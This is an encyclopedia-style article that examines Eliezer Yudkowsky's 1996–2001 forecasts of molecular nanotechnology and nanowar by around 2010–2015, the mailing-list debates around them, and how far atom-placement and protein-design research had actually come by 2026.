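# Yudkowsky's late-1990s predictions of molecular nanotechnology and nanowar by 2010–2015

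## What Yudkowsky predicted, and when

Between 1996 and 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence then in his late teens and early twenties, predicted that molecular nanotechnology would probably arrive around 2010. Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical way of making things with programmable machines the size of molecules. Yudkowsky expected armed forces to adopt it eagerly, and he thought a war fought with it could kill everyone on Earth. He thought the one likely way to prevent this was for somebody to build a machine far more intelligent than any human first. The years he named for the technology and the war have passed, and nobody has built the machines he had in mind.

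In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he later became one of the most prominent people warning that AI will cause human extinction. Critics of those warnings cite his nanotechnology forecast against him. How much it counts against him depends partly on what he forecast, and the versions people repeat differ a good deal from what he wrote.

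### Drexler's nanotechnology

The idea came from the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, who set it out for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler proposed machines that would follow a program to carry each reactive molecule to a chosen spot and bond it there, whereas chemists ordinarily mix enormous numbers of molecules and let them collide. The central machine is the assembler, which the encyclopedia article *K. Eric Drexler* describes as able to build a copy of itself and other items of arbitrary complexity.

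Assemblers are both attractive and frightening because they can copy themselves. If the raw material and energy hold out, one assembler becomes about a billion after thirty rounds of doubling. Grey goo is the usual name for an accident in which self-copying machines get loose and consume their surroundings. Yudkowsky came to worry more about "nanowar", which he used in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) to mean the large-scale military use of nanotechnology. He thought it far more likely than grey goo and far deadlier.

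Yudkowsky was forecasting Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, in which assemblers build products molecule by molecule. Most people who say "nanotechnology" today mean something much broader. *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?* points out that existing computer chips already count under the definition of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research program, because their features are smaller than 100 nanometers. Chip factories don't use assemblers to build chips, so the success of small transistors has no bearing on whether Yudkowsky was right.

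AI was the rival technology in his forecasts. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He hoped to achieve this with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can repeatedly redesign itself, using the intelligence it gains each time to improve itself further, until it surpasses humans. List members called the resulting superintelligences "Powers" and their emergence "Transcendence".

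### Yudkowsky and the Extropians list

Yudkowsky was self-taught, with no degree or laboratory. He published on his own website and debated his ideas on the Extropians list, a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. On 18 November 1996, aged 17, he announced a new web essay there, "Staring into the Singularity". In the message, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), he also stated the essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

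Ten days later he wrote *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), a letter to someone whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology. In it he put the Singularity in about 2025, a date that can be reconstructed with simple arithmetic. He assumed that the human brain performs 10^17 operations a second and that the computers of the day performed 10^12. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about 25 years at eighteen months each, which leads to 2021. The computers then do the research. Their next doubling takes eighteen months, but it makes them think twice as fast, so the one after that takes nine months, the next four and a half, and so on. The series adds up to three years, which leads to about the end of 2024.

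The letter gives no date for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky, then 17, wrote only that by the time nanotechnology was as familiar as it is in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, the era of merely human intelligence would be long over. So he wasn't yet describing a race between AI and nanotechnology that AI might lose. He also called his own arguments "totally implausible" because, he said, they were too optimistic in one way and too pessimistic in another.

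In January 1999, in *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky told the list that he would not ask for more time, "even though I'm only 19", because "Zyvex won't wait". Zyvex was a small Texas company trying to build an assembler. Some readers took him seriously. Jim Fehlinger, a list member of about fifty, wrote two years later that Yudkowsky, through his web articles, was the first apparently sane and articulate person he had encountered who argued that all this might happen within Fehlinger's lifetime.

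### The dated statements

Most of the numbers come from four texts by Yudkowsky. The first is "Staring into the Singularity", which he kept revising until 2001. Ben Garfinkel (2022) quotes its passage on nanotechnology at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The second is a message of March 1999 that gives several dates. A list member who signed himself den Otter quoted it in his reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999). The third is *The Plan to Singularity*, a long strategy document that Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 and 2000 and last modified in April 2001. It contains the only full set of probabilities. The fourth is his answer to Fehlinger, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001).

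| When | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999, as den Otter quoted it | Nanowar before 2015; 2003 at the earliest | Seed AI most realistically 2020; 2006 at the most optimistic |
| "Staring into the Singularity", 1999 or later, as Garfinkel quotes it | "No later than 2010" | No date in the passage |
| The Plan, 1999–2000 (Yudkowsky) | 95% for 2002–2020; 65% for 2007–2015; median 2012, then 2010 or earlier | 2020 at the current pace; target 2005–2010 |
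| January 2001 (Yudkowsky) | Faster than expected; no new date | About 2008, with a range up to 2020 |

In the March 1999 message, the gloomiest of these, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He put the most realistic date for nanowar at least five years before the most realistic date for a seed AI, so on his central estimates nanowar would come first, and the hope lay in beating those estimates. Project Elisson, his own plan for an AI, might at best be finished in 2006. He argued against waiting for a human to become the first superintelligence with the help of nanotechnology, since that would take until 2025 at the earliest and more realistically until 2040, long after one person could use the same technology to destroy the world.

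People now quote this message as a forecast of 70%. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satire on arguments from tiny probabilities, summarizes it as a chance of 70% or more that nanotechnology would drive humanity extinct between 2003 and 2015, then reproduces the original wording. Subtracting Yudkowsky's 30% chance of survival from 100% is fair, but that 30% covered every danger, including nuclear war, and he attached no year to it. The date range is even less accurate. Yudkowsky gave 2003 as the earliest date for nanowar and "before 2015" as the most realistic one, so he did not assign a 70% probability to the period between them.

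Yudkowsky's well-known guess that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" comes from "Staring into the Singularity". The passage mentions laboratory results from 1999, so it can't belong to the essay's first version. His guess was earlier than the two other estimates he cited. He recalled that a graph of the smallest objects people could manipulate, extended forward, reached the size of atoms in about 2035, but the graph predated the microscopes that IBM researchers had used to spell the company's name in xenon atoms. He believed Drexler was by then giving a ballpark figure of 2013. Yudkowsky also called deliberate misuse of the technology a "virtual certainty".

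In the essay, Yudkowsky wrote "no later than 2010", but in the Plan, from the same period, he gave only about even odds by that year. He started there from a date of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted from Drexler in 1995, interpolated between expert guesses, and adjusted for progress since then. He put the probability at 95% for the years 2002 to 2020, 65% for 2007 to 2015, and 50% by 2012. Because of reported breakthroughs and newly announced investments, he then wrote that the 50% point "may be 2010, or earlier". The Plan is the better guide to what he believed, because in it he was trying to put numbers on his uncertainty, while in the essay he was trying to stir people up.

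Yudkowsky gave molecular nanotechnology at least a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2020 and at least a 65% chance by the end of 2015. If the remaining 35% is split evenly between the years before 2007 and the years after 2015, the 2015 figure rises to about 82%. These figures come from his curve before he moved its midpoint two years earlier.

### CRNS dates

The Plan labels all of these years "CRNS", for Current Rate No Singularity. Yudkowsky was already using the label on the Extropians list in September 1999. In *Re: Singularity?* (1999), he dated quantum computers to 2015 CRNS and the first AI beyond human level to 2020 CRNS. When a reader asked what the letters meant, he explained them in a second reply the same day.

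A CRNS date is an estimate of when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and no other technology on the list arrived first and sped it up. The date for AI assumes that nobody has nanocomputers to run it on. The 2040 date for uploading, or copying a human mind into a computer, assumes that nobody has Drexler's nanotechnology to scan the brain with. Yudkowsky never expected the dates to come true in sequence, because the arrival of one technology would make the dates for the rest obsolete.

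Yudkowsky used these predicted dates to work out deadlines. If nanotechnology was due in 2010 and AI in 2020, AI was ten years behind. He thought that gap could be closed, because work on AI was easy to fund and fairly easy to speed up. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to accelerate, so he dropped it as a way to get ahead of nanotechnology. The list also had children with altered brains starting to contribute to research in 2030, and he set that option aside for the same reasons.

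CRNS forecasts are conditional, which affects how they should be graded. The "no Singularity" condition was met, since no superintelligence appeared before 2020. The "current rate" condition is harder to judge. The possible defense that work toward assemblers slowed after 2000, and that the forecast was therefore never tested, seems too generous. Yudkowsky based the estimate partly on unconditional guesses by Drexler and other experts about when the technology would arrive. He also used it to decide how soon humanity needed a superintelligence, and for that he needed an estimate of when the technology would actually arrive.

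### Target dates and example numbers

The Plan's range of 2005 to 2010 was a target for building a seed AI, though readers often take it for a forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that 2010 should be the target and that 2005 would be better, but he immediately added that "this is not the most likely date". AI had to be ready by then to beat nanotechnology. His estimate for AI without a special effort was still 2020. Elsewhere in the document he wrote that the deadline was starting to look more like 2005. That is compatible with a midpoint of 2010 for nanotechnology, because to be safely ahead, AI would have to be finished well before the year in which nanotechnology became an even bet.

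Within a year or so, the Plan's target had become a prediction. In October 2000 the new Singularity Institute published a "best guess" that its own AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, while warning that this depended heavily on funding. It is therefore wrong to quote the Plan as forecasting AI by 2010, although Yudkowsky's institute was forecasting something close to that by the end of 2000.

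When Fehlinger remarked that the date of the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008, Yudkowsky gave four reasons. He believed he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain by three or four orders of magnitude. Nanotechnology had moved "waay faster than I expected", and so to a lesser extent had other fields. Finally, he used to look for a date by which the Singularity would surely have come, by asking how absurd it was to imagine himself ever collecting a pension, but now he wanted an early date, so that he would know when to do anything he wanted to do before the Singularity. Some of the shift from 2025 to 2008 therefore didn't reflect a change of belief. He later said much the same about the range of 2005 to 2020. His real guess had been around 2008 to 2015,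 and he had widened it until a date outside the range seemed unlikely.

The other figure, a 30% chance of nanowar, comes from an illustrative example in the Plan. Yudkowsky is explaining how to choose between actions by multiplying the probability of each future by its value and adding up the results. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while another has chances of 20% and 45%. The second action is better if nanowar is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. He wrote that he had never used the arithmetic himself and that getting relative sizes right to within a factor of ten was enough. The March 1999 message also contains a 30% figure, but that was a real estimate of the chance of surviving.

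### How firmly he held the forecast

Yudkowsky hedged his predictions. In *Major Technologies*, the January 1999 message that began the exchange about Zyvex, he called nanotechnology "a wild card that could stay unplayed or enter the game at any time", which on its face allows for the technology never arriving. In the Plan, he wrote that it was equally possible for AI and nanotechnology to develop "at a more relaxed rate" than the frantic pace of the early Web.

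The second hedge is smaller than it sounds. He went on to say that nobody could count on finishing an AI by 2005 or on having until 2020, and in a later chapter he wrote that he would be overjoyed to have that long. The slow case he had in mind seems to have been roughly 2020, which his 95% range already reached. His probabilities therefore leave little room for assemblers still not existing in the 2020s. The wild-card remark does leave room for that, but he made it before publishing any probabilities, and the ones he published don't reflect the same openness.

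Yudkowsky was surer about what would follow once the technology existed, though his confidence varied with where he was writing. Later in the January 1999 exchange, he briefly described the military situation and concluded, "So the world will blow up." A year later, in *Re: transhuman-digest V1 #562*, he told another correspondent that without Powers "we're gonna get wiped out by a nanowar". He was more careful in The Plan. There he projected that nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened, but in more detail he thought it likely that most of the Earth's population would be casualties and gave only "a significant probability" to the death of everyone. He also admitted that he found it hard to picture the particular steps from the invention to the catastrophe.

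## Why he expected war, and what his contemporaries replied

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel lists near-term extinction from nanotechnology among the predictions that Yudkowsky got wrong. Yudkowsky expected this because he believed that assemblers were close, that countries with assemblers would end up fighting, and that only a superintelligence could prevent such a war. His critics on the Extropians list seldom rejected all three beliefs. Den Otter built his own plans around Yudkowsky's dates but thought he should fear the superintelligence instead of the assemblers. Billy Brown, another list member, agreed that the weapons would be dreadful but doubted that anybody would have to use them.

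### Why he thought assemblers were close

Yudkowsky argued for an early date mostly by listing ideas about nanotechnology that no longer sounded ridiculous. In the Plan, he recalled the time before the scanning tunnelling microscope, whose needle can push single atoms around a surface. He also recalled when people still argued over whether anyone could form a chemical bond by mechanical manipulation, which someone had since done. *Time* and *Business Week* now ran articles on nanotechnology, which he remembered as "a loony dream". He worried that Drexler's book had given the field too long a head start for AI to catch up.

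Two of Yudkowsky's three laboratory examples were at least ten years old, which makes them poor evidence that the field had taken off "in the past few years". IBM physicists built the microscope in 1981, when he was about two, and the xenon-atom demonstration dates from 1989. He says elsewhere in the Plan that he had lived with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven. An assembler also has to be the size of a molecule and able to copy itself, whereas the microscope was a laboratory instrument that moved atoms one at a time and couldn't build another microscope.

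Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, the writer Yudkowsky relied on most for his prediction of war, disagreed with him about the date. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Gubrud wrote that there was no race to build assemblers because nobody was close. He thought it reasonable to expect assemblers within a few decades, but foolish to think that a small team could build them in the near term, and said a serious effort would cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky was meanwhile following the nanotechnology company Zyvex.

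He also expected things to move very fast once the first assembler existed. In August 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, gave den Otter a timetable that starts on the day of the invention:

| Time after the first assembler | What he expected |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Self-copying weapons |
| 6 months | Spaceships |
| 1 year | Defenses against accidental grey goo |
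| 2 years | A working lunar colony |
| 4 years | Uploading |

Yudkowsky predicted that nanotech weapons would arrive nine months before even the easier kind of defense, and he added that there would never be a defense against the weapons.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member of the list, had complained in March that its members didn't check their ideas about Powers against reality. The complaint applies just as well to a timetable like this one. He wrote that technology doesn't necessarily jump, that economics always plays a part, and that if one group knows something, many others probably know it too or are close. He took the word "calibration" for checking ideas against reality from Lyle Burkhead, who ran a skeptical website called Geniebusters. Burkhead quoted Sandberg with approval and told the list that to an outsider its members looked as far out of touch with reality as the Scientologists.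 Brown replied that Burkhead made sweeping statements about fields he knew nothing about.

Burkhead was rude but made a good point about calibration. The timetable leaves out costs, factories and time for fixing designs that don't work. In the Plan, Yudkowsky conceded that he could find no account of what stages nanotechnology would pass through, or of how long the software for each would take. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast in months. But Sandberg's remark about many groups arriving together is less comforting than it seems, because Gubrud thought war was most likely between roughly equal rivals.

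### Why deterrence would fail

In 1997 Yudkowsky still thought that a few countries with nanotechnology might coexist. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher on the list, had suggested that the first country to get it would rule the world. Mark Grant, another member, parodied this by rewriting Bostrom's sentence as a post about nuclear weapons in 1937 and about gunpowder in 1337. Yudkowsky answered that nanotechnology, unlike gunpowder, could subdue an enemy within days, and that it also reproduces, so everyone can have it. He expected three or four such powers to be about as stable as the nuclear standoff, more or less so depending on the chance that a first strike would succeed, but wrote "We'd be doomed" of a world with more than a hundred.

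By January 1999 he had read Gubrud, whose paper he called the only "halfway sane analysis" he had seen, and had dropped the stable case. Nuclear deterrence works as long as each side can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. Yudkowsky now argued that nanotechnology would undo this because it is more destructive than nuclear weapons, a country can develop it with less visible preparation, a first strike is more likely to succeed, and the attacker stands to gain more. He didn't say what the larger gains were, but presumably a victor could keep what it conquered. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to nanotechnology might therefore fire its missiles while they were still effective.

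Gubrud explained how nanotechnology could lead to war. He pointed out that an arms race is unstable if getting ahead brings a real advantage, and that self-copying factories make the advantage enormous. He supposed that an assembler system might copy itself in fifteen minutes. A country that started an hour late would be four doublings behind, or outnumbered sixteen to one, and Gubrud thought that even a lead of a few to one might guarantee that a surprise attack would succeed. The buildup could use up the available materials within a day, leaving diplomats very little time.

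Gubrud also thought that a crisis between two fully armed sides would be unstable, because striking first would give either one an advantage. Their machines would be mixed together in the oceans and in orbit, and the more machines there were, the closer each would be to its nearest enemy and the less time a strike would take. If one side attacked everywhere at once, much of the other's force would be destroyed before an order to hit back could reach it, even at the speed of light. Missile submarines had steadied the Cold War because nobody could find them, but he expected swarms of tiny sensors to change that.

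Yudkowsky went further than Gubrud in several ways. He expected the end of the world, while Gubrud was warning of another world war. Gubrud thought nuclear weapons would keep deterring attacks until nanotechnology was very refined, partly because radiation would damage the tiny machines. He also thought it unlikely that any one country would get a decisive lead. He proposed starting with a treaty against weapons in orbit and mutual inspection, and ending with a single international security system, though he admitted that this would take unprecedented cooperation. Yudkowsky shared Gubrud's diagnosis but left out the remedy. One of his rules in the Plan was not to get sidetracked into problems of sociology or politics, and in March 2000 he told a list member who hoped to prevent a nanowar that "in the long run, the task is hopeless".

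His account of how the war would start was sketchy. He told den Otter that if Zyvex built an assembler, the US government would confiscate it, unless Zyvex could keep it secret until the company was strong enough to fight the government and win. The government would then conquer the world or keep the secret, or the secret would get out and somebody would launch a nuclear strike. He wasn't sure what would happen but thought the result would be a dictatorship or a nanowar. His reasoning relied on his maxim that people always use technologies with military potential. Nuclear weapons fit the maxim, since the United States dropped two of them on Japan. But his argument required all-out use against an equal, which hadn't happened in the fifty years since. In the Plan, he attributed this to inherent limitations of nuclear weapons that nanoweapons lack.

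When he called prevention hopeless, a member posting as Zero Powers asked why mutually assured destruction wouldn't work as it had before. Another, signing as Robert, suggested that there might be less to fight about. If China wanted Taiwan, he said, the Taiwanese could build a second island, move there and hand over the first. Gubrud had considered this kind of abundance and expected it to cause new conflicts over oceans and territory in space that nobody could previously exploit. He expected trade to decline at the same time, removing one of the reasons for keeping the peace.

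Brown objected more specifically that the outcome depended on whether computers learned to design machines automatically before or after the first assembler. If they learned well before, the first country to arm would be weeks ahead of everyone and could dominate the world. He doubted it would act decisively enough, and expected a very short arms race and a war that killed nearly everyone. If primitive assemblers and automatic design arrived together, governments would have time to adjust, and the countries likely to get there first wanted neither suicide nor world conquest. This seems to me the right point to challenge, because Yudkowsky's timetable simply assumes that automatic design comes well before the first assembler.

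They also disagreed about the nuclear strike. Brown held that countries had never had nearly enough nuclear weapons to end civilization, even at the height of the Cold War. He thought a nuclear war would now, at worst, set industry back to its level before the Second World War for a couple of decades, after which the Singularity would come anyway. Yudkowsky found this reassuring but doubted that humanity would do better the second time. He guessed that the resources for nanotechnology would recover sooner than the Internet.

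### Shields

Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology. The institute hoped to protect the world with "active shields", defensive machines that would work like an immune system. Brown pointed out that people there took the danger seriously and had thought hard about it. Yudkowsky replied that active shields were "a pipe dream". He said they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but military replicators would always defeat them.

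His reason was that an attacker could use nuclear weapons against the shield. Later that month he suggested that nanotechnology might make fusion bombs that need no uranium, and offered this as support for his general thesis that it would favor attackers even more than nuclear weapons had. Brown agreed that nanotechnology could be destructive but disputed the physics. He argued that it rearranges atoms and can't alter their nuclei, so it might produce a one-kilogram bomb but not a one-milligram bomb. He also thought cheap robots of many sizes would fight better than swarms of microscopic ones. Yudkowsky answered that microscopic robots could link arms to form a robot of any size, then separate into dust when anyone came looking.

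Brown had the better argument about the physics, but Yudkowsky's case didn't depend on the tiny bombs. It depended on attack being easier than defense, and ordinary warheads might be enough for that. Gubrud was less sure that attack would be easier. He thought assemblers could dig deep shelters within days, and that these might protect whole populations from a limited nuclear attack, though he expected the shelters to make war more tempting.

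### Death or Singularity

In June 1999 Yudkowsky argued that a free society with nanotechnology couldn't last, because any research laboratory could make either a self-copying weapon or a computer far more powerful than a human brain, and sooner or later some laboratory would. He saw only "two stable states, death and Singularity". Death was stable because it would be permanent, and Singularity was stable because a superintelligence could stop anyone from building the weapon.

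The argument is good but limited, because it depends heavily on the word "free". Two months later Yudkowsky named dictatorship as a possible ending to the Zyvex story, and a government that kept every assembler to itself might also be stable. Gubrud's security system is another possibility, if countries could build it. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires both to be very unlikely, and he gave little argument for that.

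Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could escape the choice by stopping nanotechnology. He told den Otter that he could discourage only the people he had influence with, and that they were probably the best people to have the technology. Den Otter thought good sportsmanship was out of place in a race this important. Yudkowsky answered that attacks on nanotechnologists would invite attacks on AI researchers.

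He also ruled out uploading as too slow, citing a date of 2040 that he attributed to a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. Den Otter looked up the paper and couldn't find the estimate. Yudkowsky checked, agreed that it wasn't there, and said he still seemed to remember reading it somewhere.

### The coin flip

In March 1999, in a passage that Brown quoted, Yudkowsky called it "a fifty-fifty coinflip" whether superintelligences (the "Powers") would treat humans well. But he thought the chance of good treatment, even after allowing for everything that had to happen first, was ten times larger than the chance of all other happy outcomes combined.

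That same week he had put humanity's chance of making it at no more than 30%. If he was counting only futures that turn out well for people, the two estimates imply that AI had at most about a 55% chance of arriving in time. Half of 55% is about 27%, and all the other good outcomes add a tenth of that, for a total of about 30%.

Brown gave humanity "a very good chance" without an early AI, because he expected progress gradual enough for people to cope with. Given those odds, it would be reckless to hurry toward a machine with a 50% chance of killing everyone, since that gamble makes sense only if the alternative is much worse. Brown still wanted to hurry, but only because he thought the Powers would be harmless and that people would die of old age while they waited.

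Den Otter objected to the coin flip itself. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and thought a superintelligence far more dangerous, because nobody could predict or fight it. He wanted to move to Mars, delay the Singularity, and become a Power before anyone else did. By July he was calling Yudkowsky's approach "reckless to the point of being suicidal".

Yudkowsky replied that the chance of a Mars colony was effectively zero. If only one human could ever become a Power, he argued, den Otter's chance of being that human was at best one in a hundred, and everyone who wanted to be that human would sabotage the others. He also argued that delay left more time for a war, and that a Power, unlike goo, might choose to spare people. In August he added that dying by nanotechnology was no better than dying by AI, and that "an AI can have a conscience".

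Den Otter said that an AI would have a will but not necessarily a conscience, and that the military might well build the first one. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point, wondering whether he was being as naive about the abuse of AI as he thought Zyvex was about weapons. He also wondered whether any technology able to save the world could blow it up two years earlier. He was counting on AI to jump from below human intelligence to far above it so quickly that nobody would have time to misuse it. In September, Den Otter concluded that sabotage and letting Yudkowsky continue would both probably get everyone killed.

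Gubrud's paper includes another objection that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have taken up in these exchanges. Gubrud thought that advanced AI could set off the same arms race without any assemblers, by running factories and armies on its own. He also thought the world would cope better if assemblers came early, before AI could speed up their development, whereas Yudkowsky wanted AI to come first.

### The Plan and its fallbacks

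Yudkowsky wrote the Plan as a way to get AI built before the deadline. He didn't think a private project could move fast enough. He proposed instead to give away the core of an AI as open-source software, promote it to companies as a programming aid, and let an industry grow around it as one had around the Web. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the prototype and later for the seed AI. He guessed that about $100,000 would get the work started, with $300,000 available to keep it going for three years.

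The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in July 2000. Yudkowsky then wrote in a note added to the Plan that a private team could perhaps build the seed AI after all, so the open-source project and the AI industry might be unnecessary. The institute began as an attempt to build a superintelligence quickly, and fear of nanotechnology was a main reason for the hurry.

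If nanotechnology came first anyway, the Plan's most important fallback was an AI designed in advance. It would be too inefficient to run on existing computers, but nanotechnology would soon provide much faster ones, and the AI would make up for its stupidity by searching vastly more possibilities. In his March 2000 message, Yudkowsky asked for at least 10^17 operations a second, and preferably 10^21, which he described as a hundred times human capacity at a hundred times human speed. He wanted nanowar held off for a couple of years after such computers appeared, and the machines given to four people, including himself.

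He also wanted survival stations in space, so that some humans would outlive a war on Earth and eventually build an AI. The stations had to exist before military nanotechnology did. He expected weapons to take three months and spaceships six, so the stations would be late unless engineers designed them well in advance. Brown had already told den Otter that an industrial civilization needs hundreds of thousands of specialists, and several million people to make progress. Gubrud called escape into space "unrealistic fantasy", arguing that a war would follow the settlers and might target them first.

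In case nanotechnology provoked a nuclear war, Yudkowsky suggested storing knowledge of AI and computers somewhere likely to survive, perhaps in Australia. He thought such a war might set civilization back ten to fifty years, after which the race would begin again.

### Who else was afraid

The fear of nanotechnology reached well beyond the mailing list. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species (Joy 2000, *Why the future doesn't need us*). He was much harder to dismiss than Yudkowsky, who was twenty and self-taught.

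In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked the sudden disasters that might wipe out intelligent life on Earth. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, with a badly programmed superintelligence fourth and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. His reasons were close to Yudkowsky's. A destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to build than a shield against it, and building the replicator would require no rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could find. Even if shields came first, countries might still enter the kind of arms race Gubrud had described.

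Bostrom's entry on nanotechnology gives no date, so it supports Yudkowsky's view of the danger but not his date of 2010. It also wasn't an independent opinion, since the two men had been discussing nanotechnology on the same mailing list since at least 1997.

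## What happened, claim by claim

Yudkowsky used "molecular nanotechnology" in Drexler's sense, so his prediction should be judged by that definition. It requires a molecular machine that follows a program, positions reactive molecules, and makes many different structures, including copies of itself. An easier test would drop the self-copying and allow a machine of any size that could build varied three-dimensional objects to order, molecule by molecule. As of December 2026, nobody has built a machine that passes either test. Even Ventura's friendly account of Drexler's ideas, *Engines of Creation at 40* (2026), calls the molecular factory "a long-term goal".

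### Placing atoms

The microscope that Yudkowsky cited as a sign of rapid progress became more useful, but slowly. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a survey by the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported that most experimenters were still putting metal atoms on smooth metal surfaces. This was fairly easy, and the results held together only at very low temperatures. A few groups had gone further. In 2000 one team used a microscope tip to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Another group had learned to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, and Australian researchers used that method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal. The council saw "a vast gulf" between these experiments and factory production.

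It also roughly estimated when industry would reach the scale of atoms. Chip factories were then making features 90 nanometers wide. If the smallest feature kept halving every five years, it would shrink to about a third of a nanometer, roughly the width of an atom, after eight halvings, or about 40 years, around 2046. Yudkowsky had remembered a similar graph that reached atoms in about 2035, but he dismissed it because IBM had already moved atoms. Moving a few atoms in a laboratory is very different from manufacturing at that scale, and the graph has so far held up better than his own guess of 2010.

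By 2010 researchers could swap single atoms between a microscope tip and a surface to write patterns, and could make out the chemical structure of a single molecule. By 2015 they had also used a tip to start molecules linking into chains. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) include these experiments in their history of the field in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They write that most such work produced structures lying flat along a surface. The earliest demonstration they cite of "mechanosynthesis", in which the experimenter makes a bond by positioning the reactants in three dimensions, dates from 2023.

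Their own experiment is the closest thing to a current assembler program. They work at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. One of them is Ralph Merkle, whose paper Yudkowsky misremembered in his argument with den Otter.

The team sets tall "tool" molecules upright on a flat surface, cools everything to 4 degrees above absolute zero, and lowers a silicon chip toward them. Each tool carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine cap. The team first strips two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving a reactive spot, and then removes the tool's cap. They line up the tool with the spot and bring the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a meter, checking after each step. When the carbon bonds to the silicon, they pull back, and the carbon pair breaks away from the tool and stays on the chip. They then repeat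 the process with a fresh tool.

In this way they drew an X out of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. They also made chains of four carbon atoms by adding a second pair on top of an earlier one. Their most complicated sequence put two of these chains side by side in four steps, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time.

Those rates are impressive for single-molecule chemistry but far too low for an assembler. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the eight-atom sequence works about 70% of the time. Even if every step were 97% reliable, a hundred steps in a row would succeed only about 5% of the time without error correction. The team's microscope, like IBM's, also can't copy itself.

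Two other projects from 2026 sound closer to Drexler's vision than they are. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee have trained an AI system to move individual molecules into chosen patterns (AZoNano 2026, *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom*), but it needed more than 25 hours to build one structure (Adrien 2026, *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*). Atomic Machines has raised $250 million for a "matter compiler" that makes tiny machines directly from code (Popa 2026, *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*). These are micro-machines, though, and the company isn't assembling them molecule by molecule.

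### The protein route

"Staring into the Singularity" relied on another route to an assembler, through proteins. Living cells already contain programmable molecular machines such as ribosomes, which link amino acids together in the order specified by a strand of RNA. If engineers could design new proteins as freely as they design machine parts, they might build simple molecular machines in water, use those to build better ones, and eventually stop relying on biological molecules. Drexler still recommended this kind of strategy in 2003.

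Engineers can now do the first part. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose AI models had designed new proteins using reasoning and code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to five targets, and specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (about 11%) stuck to their targets, with at least one success for every target. The specialized program RFdiffusion achieved 19% in its original paper. GPT-6 did better at redesigning the parts of existing small antibodies that grip their targets, where 128 of 182 new versions worked.

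No assembler has followed. A protein that sticks to its target is useful in medicine, but an assembler also has to pick up a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen place, bond it there, and then do something different when the program changes. A ribosome does this for one kind of product, and nobody has designed a version that builds in diamond or silicon. Protein design was only one of several hard problems on this route. It succeeded only recently, so it is too early to rule the route out.

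Researchers can also fold DNA into programmed shapes roughly 100 nanometers across by choosing sequences that stick to one another in the right places and letting the strands pair up on their own. The National Research Council pointed out that all such self-assembly lacks a built-in way to correct errors, so the more parts an object has, the more likely it is to have a serious defect.

### Whether assemblers are possible

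Yudkowsky's forecast could have failed because assemblers are hard to build or because they are impossible. In *Chemical & Engineering News*, Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, debated whether assemblers are possible (Baum 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*).

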